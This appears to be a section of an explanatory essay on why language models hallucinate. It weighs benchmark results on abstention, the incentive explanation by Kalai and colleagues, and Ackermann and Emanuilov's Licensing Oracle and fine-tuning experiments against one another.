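The table shows the effect on SimpleQA when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are approximate because they were calculated from the published average scores with and without a penalty of 1.

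| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The method prevented roughly two to four errors for each correct answer lost, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank all of these models lower for using it.

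Stating a penalty of 1 in the prompt also changed how the models behaved without the method. GPT-5's average penalized score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by only 0.03. Adding the consistency check improved all four models' scores further.

But the models didn't adjust enough to harsher penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct, although under the stated rule, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being correct was above 75%.

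Kalai and colleagues report that the method also helped when there was no penalty and the prompt told the models to guess. In that condition, however, they told the models to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The small gain came from a second attempt, so it provides little evidence about abstention.

The experiment changed prompts and scores but trained no model. It shows that stating the penalty for wrong answers removes a reason not to adopt a cautious method, but not that developers would respond by building models that hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty, and a model that is cautious only when the prompt states one would still give those users made-up answers, such as invented birthdays.

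### Are errors inevitable only for base models?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to the claim that it is inevitable for all language models is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The program can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to anything the database and calculator don't cover. In a talk on their work, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

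The phrase "only for base models" is shorthand. The theorem shows that errors are unavoidable only for models that are calibrated to their training text, and post-training can break that calibration. In their summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

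*Hallucination Is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) uses computability theory to argue for the opposite conclusion. No single language model can learn every computable function, so each model will get some truth wrong. But this argument counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, even when the model abstains and tells the user nothing false.

The database program is equally extreme in the other direction. It avoids errors by giving up nearly everything that makes a language model useful, including the ability to answer a question whose exact wording is new. Vempala's "in principle" therefore leaves open how many correct answers a model would have to give up in practice to avoid the false ones. Search reduces that number, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

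### The claim that transformers cannot represent ignorance

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, a reply from December 2025, Ackermann and Emanuilov reject the incentive explanation and offer one close to the interpolation argument. They say a transformer learns how words go together and, where its training data are sparse, "necessarily interpolates fictional continuations" to keep the text coherent. They expect these sparse regions to produce invented details about obscure people, references that don't exist, and blends of unrelated entities that share superficial patterns. The last prediction fits the damage that Kaplan and colleagues caused with realistic place names.

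Ackermann and Emanuilov therefore conclude that rewards can't solve hallucination, for two reasons. The model has to continue the text, so it can't withhold an answer. It also has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing. Sparse data produce a weak statistical signal, but the model doesn't recognize that something is missing. It can learn to write "I don't know", but only as another verbal pattern that appears when a prompt resembles earlier prompts with that reply.

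The point about withholding an answer proves little, because the network must produce tokens, but those tokens can be "I don't know" instead of a date.

Ferrando and colleagues found directions in Gemma that conflict with the claim about internal states. These directions mark unknown names even in the base model and can make the chat version abstain, so a reply that depends on them is more than a reaction to the prompt's wording.

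When current models abstain also depends on what they know. In the AA-Omniscience results, Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48% of the questions correctly and 2% incorrectly from memory, and left most of the others unanswered. If its abstentions were unrelated to its knowledge, it would have got about 96% right by answering everything, but the best model on that test gets 79%. Argon must therefore have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA also suggest this. About 43% of the answers it chose to give were right, compared with only about 9% of the extra answers it gave when told to guess.

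Outsiders can't inspect either of these commercial systems, so a separate checker might be responsible for their abstentions. The open Gemma models provide clearer evidence, and they are much worse at abstaining.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is stronger for familiar subjects. A model may recognise Obama, associate him strongly with Chicago and show little internal sign of an error. But they are wrong to extend this to all missing knowledge.

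### The Licensing Oracle

Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence comes from an earlier paper, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). The Licensing Oracle is a program that checks a model's claims against a knowledge graph, a database of statements with a subject, a relation and an object. One such statement is that the Colorado River is 2,334,000 metres long.

The system retrieves the part of the graph relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer. Another program breaks the answer into claims of the same three-part form. The Oracle checks that each claim is in the graph and follows rules, such as that a tributary must be a river and a length must be positive. If any claim is missing or breaks a rule, the system replies "I don't know".

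Ackermann and Emanuilov built a graph of 118,047 statements about American rivers and used questions about the same data to compare several systems.

| System | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| The same, fine-tuned on the facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| The same, fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| The same, with retrieved text | 23,781 | 89.5% |
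| Retrieval from the graph, with the Oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

The Oracle let through no false answers, and every abstention was appropriate by the paper's standard. On 595 questions about which philosophers influenced each other, accuracy was 89.0%, again with no false answers.

Much of this follows from the design. The Oracle blocks any claim that isn't in the graph, and the same graph determines which answers are correct, so a false answer can almost never pass. The evaluation also assumes that the program extracts every claim perfectly. A language model supplied about 15% of the graph's attributes to fill gaps in the source. If that model made up a river's length, the Oracle would accept it and the test would mark it correct.

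However, the Oracle rejected only half of the claims that violated its rules. The conclusion also mentions unnecessary abstentions, which is inconsistent with every abstention being appropriate. Retrieval was as accurate without the Oracle as with it, so the large gain over the plain model came from looking facts up. The Oracle turned the remaining errors into abstentions. This is valuable, but it works only for facts in the graph. The Oracle can't yet handle an ambiguous question ("Which Colorado?") or a fact that changes over time.

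The case against training rests on the Gemma experiments, which are weak. Ackermann and Emanuilov ran each one only once and tested the original and fine-tuned models on different numbers of questions. The model fine-tuned on the facts scored far below the 20% they give for random guessing among five options. Ignorance alone wouldn't cause that, so the fine-tuning may have damaged the form of its answers.

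The model fine-tuned to abstain did so on 63.7% of the questions where it should have, and 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate. The other 43.3% were on questions it should have answered. Ackermann and Emanuilov call the 56.7% barely better than chance, which they take to be 50%. But a model that abstained at random would be right at a rate equal to the share of test questions that called for abstention. The fine-tuned model did clearly better than chance if that share was 30%, and worse if it was 80%.

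In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov trained a model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced wrong answers. They never rewarded a model for abstaining or penalised it for errors, so the experiment didn't test the incentive explanation. They nevertheless present the results as showing that hallucination persists when incentives favour abstention. The success of an external checker also doesn't show that no other method could work.

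Like the database and calculator of Kalai and colleagues, the Oracle avoids false answers by consulting a store of facts and abstaining on everything else. Kalai and colleagues use their system to show that hallucination is avoidable, while the Oracle is used to show that a transformer can't avoid it on its own.

### Disagreements that evidence can settle

The choice between Karpathy's term "dreams" and the terms "bullshit" and "confabulation" is mostly one of vocabulary. Someone who calls all output a dream and someone who counts false outputs as errors can make the same predictions about which birthdays DeepSeek-V3 will give. If a model has learned to abstain only when it hasn't learned the answer, whether that counts as knowing its own ignorance is also partly a matter of words.

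One can test Ackermann and Emanuilov's account by training a model to abstain on questions about people, then asking it differently worded questions about minerals. The model should fail to abstain if abstention is only a response to familiar cues, but the training should carry over if abstention depends on a general signal of missing knowledge.

The incentive explanation predicts that a model that loses points for errors during training will hallucinate less than a copy trained only on right-or-wrong rewards. Wei, Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison in *TruthRL* (2025). They used separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations, and report fewer hallucinations than with right-or-wrong rewards. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that only an external checker helps, though it doesn't establish that rewards caused hallucination in the first place.

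The remedy should depend on whether a model lacks a fact or has learned it but retrieves something else. More training on the fact should help in the first case and do less in the second. Abstention training should also work better when the model lacks the fact, as it did when Cheang and colleagues taught Llama to decline to answer. Better grading can make a model abstain when it is uncertain, but when a misleading association produces the answer, the model may not be uncertain enough to abstain.
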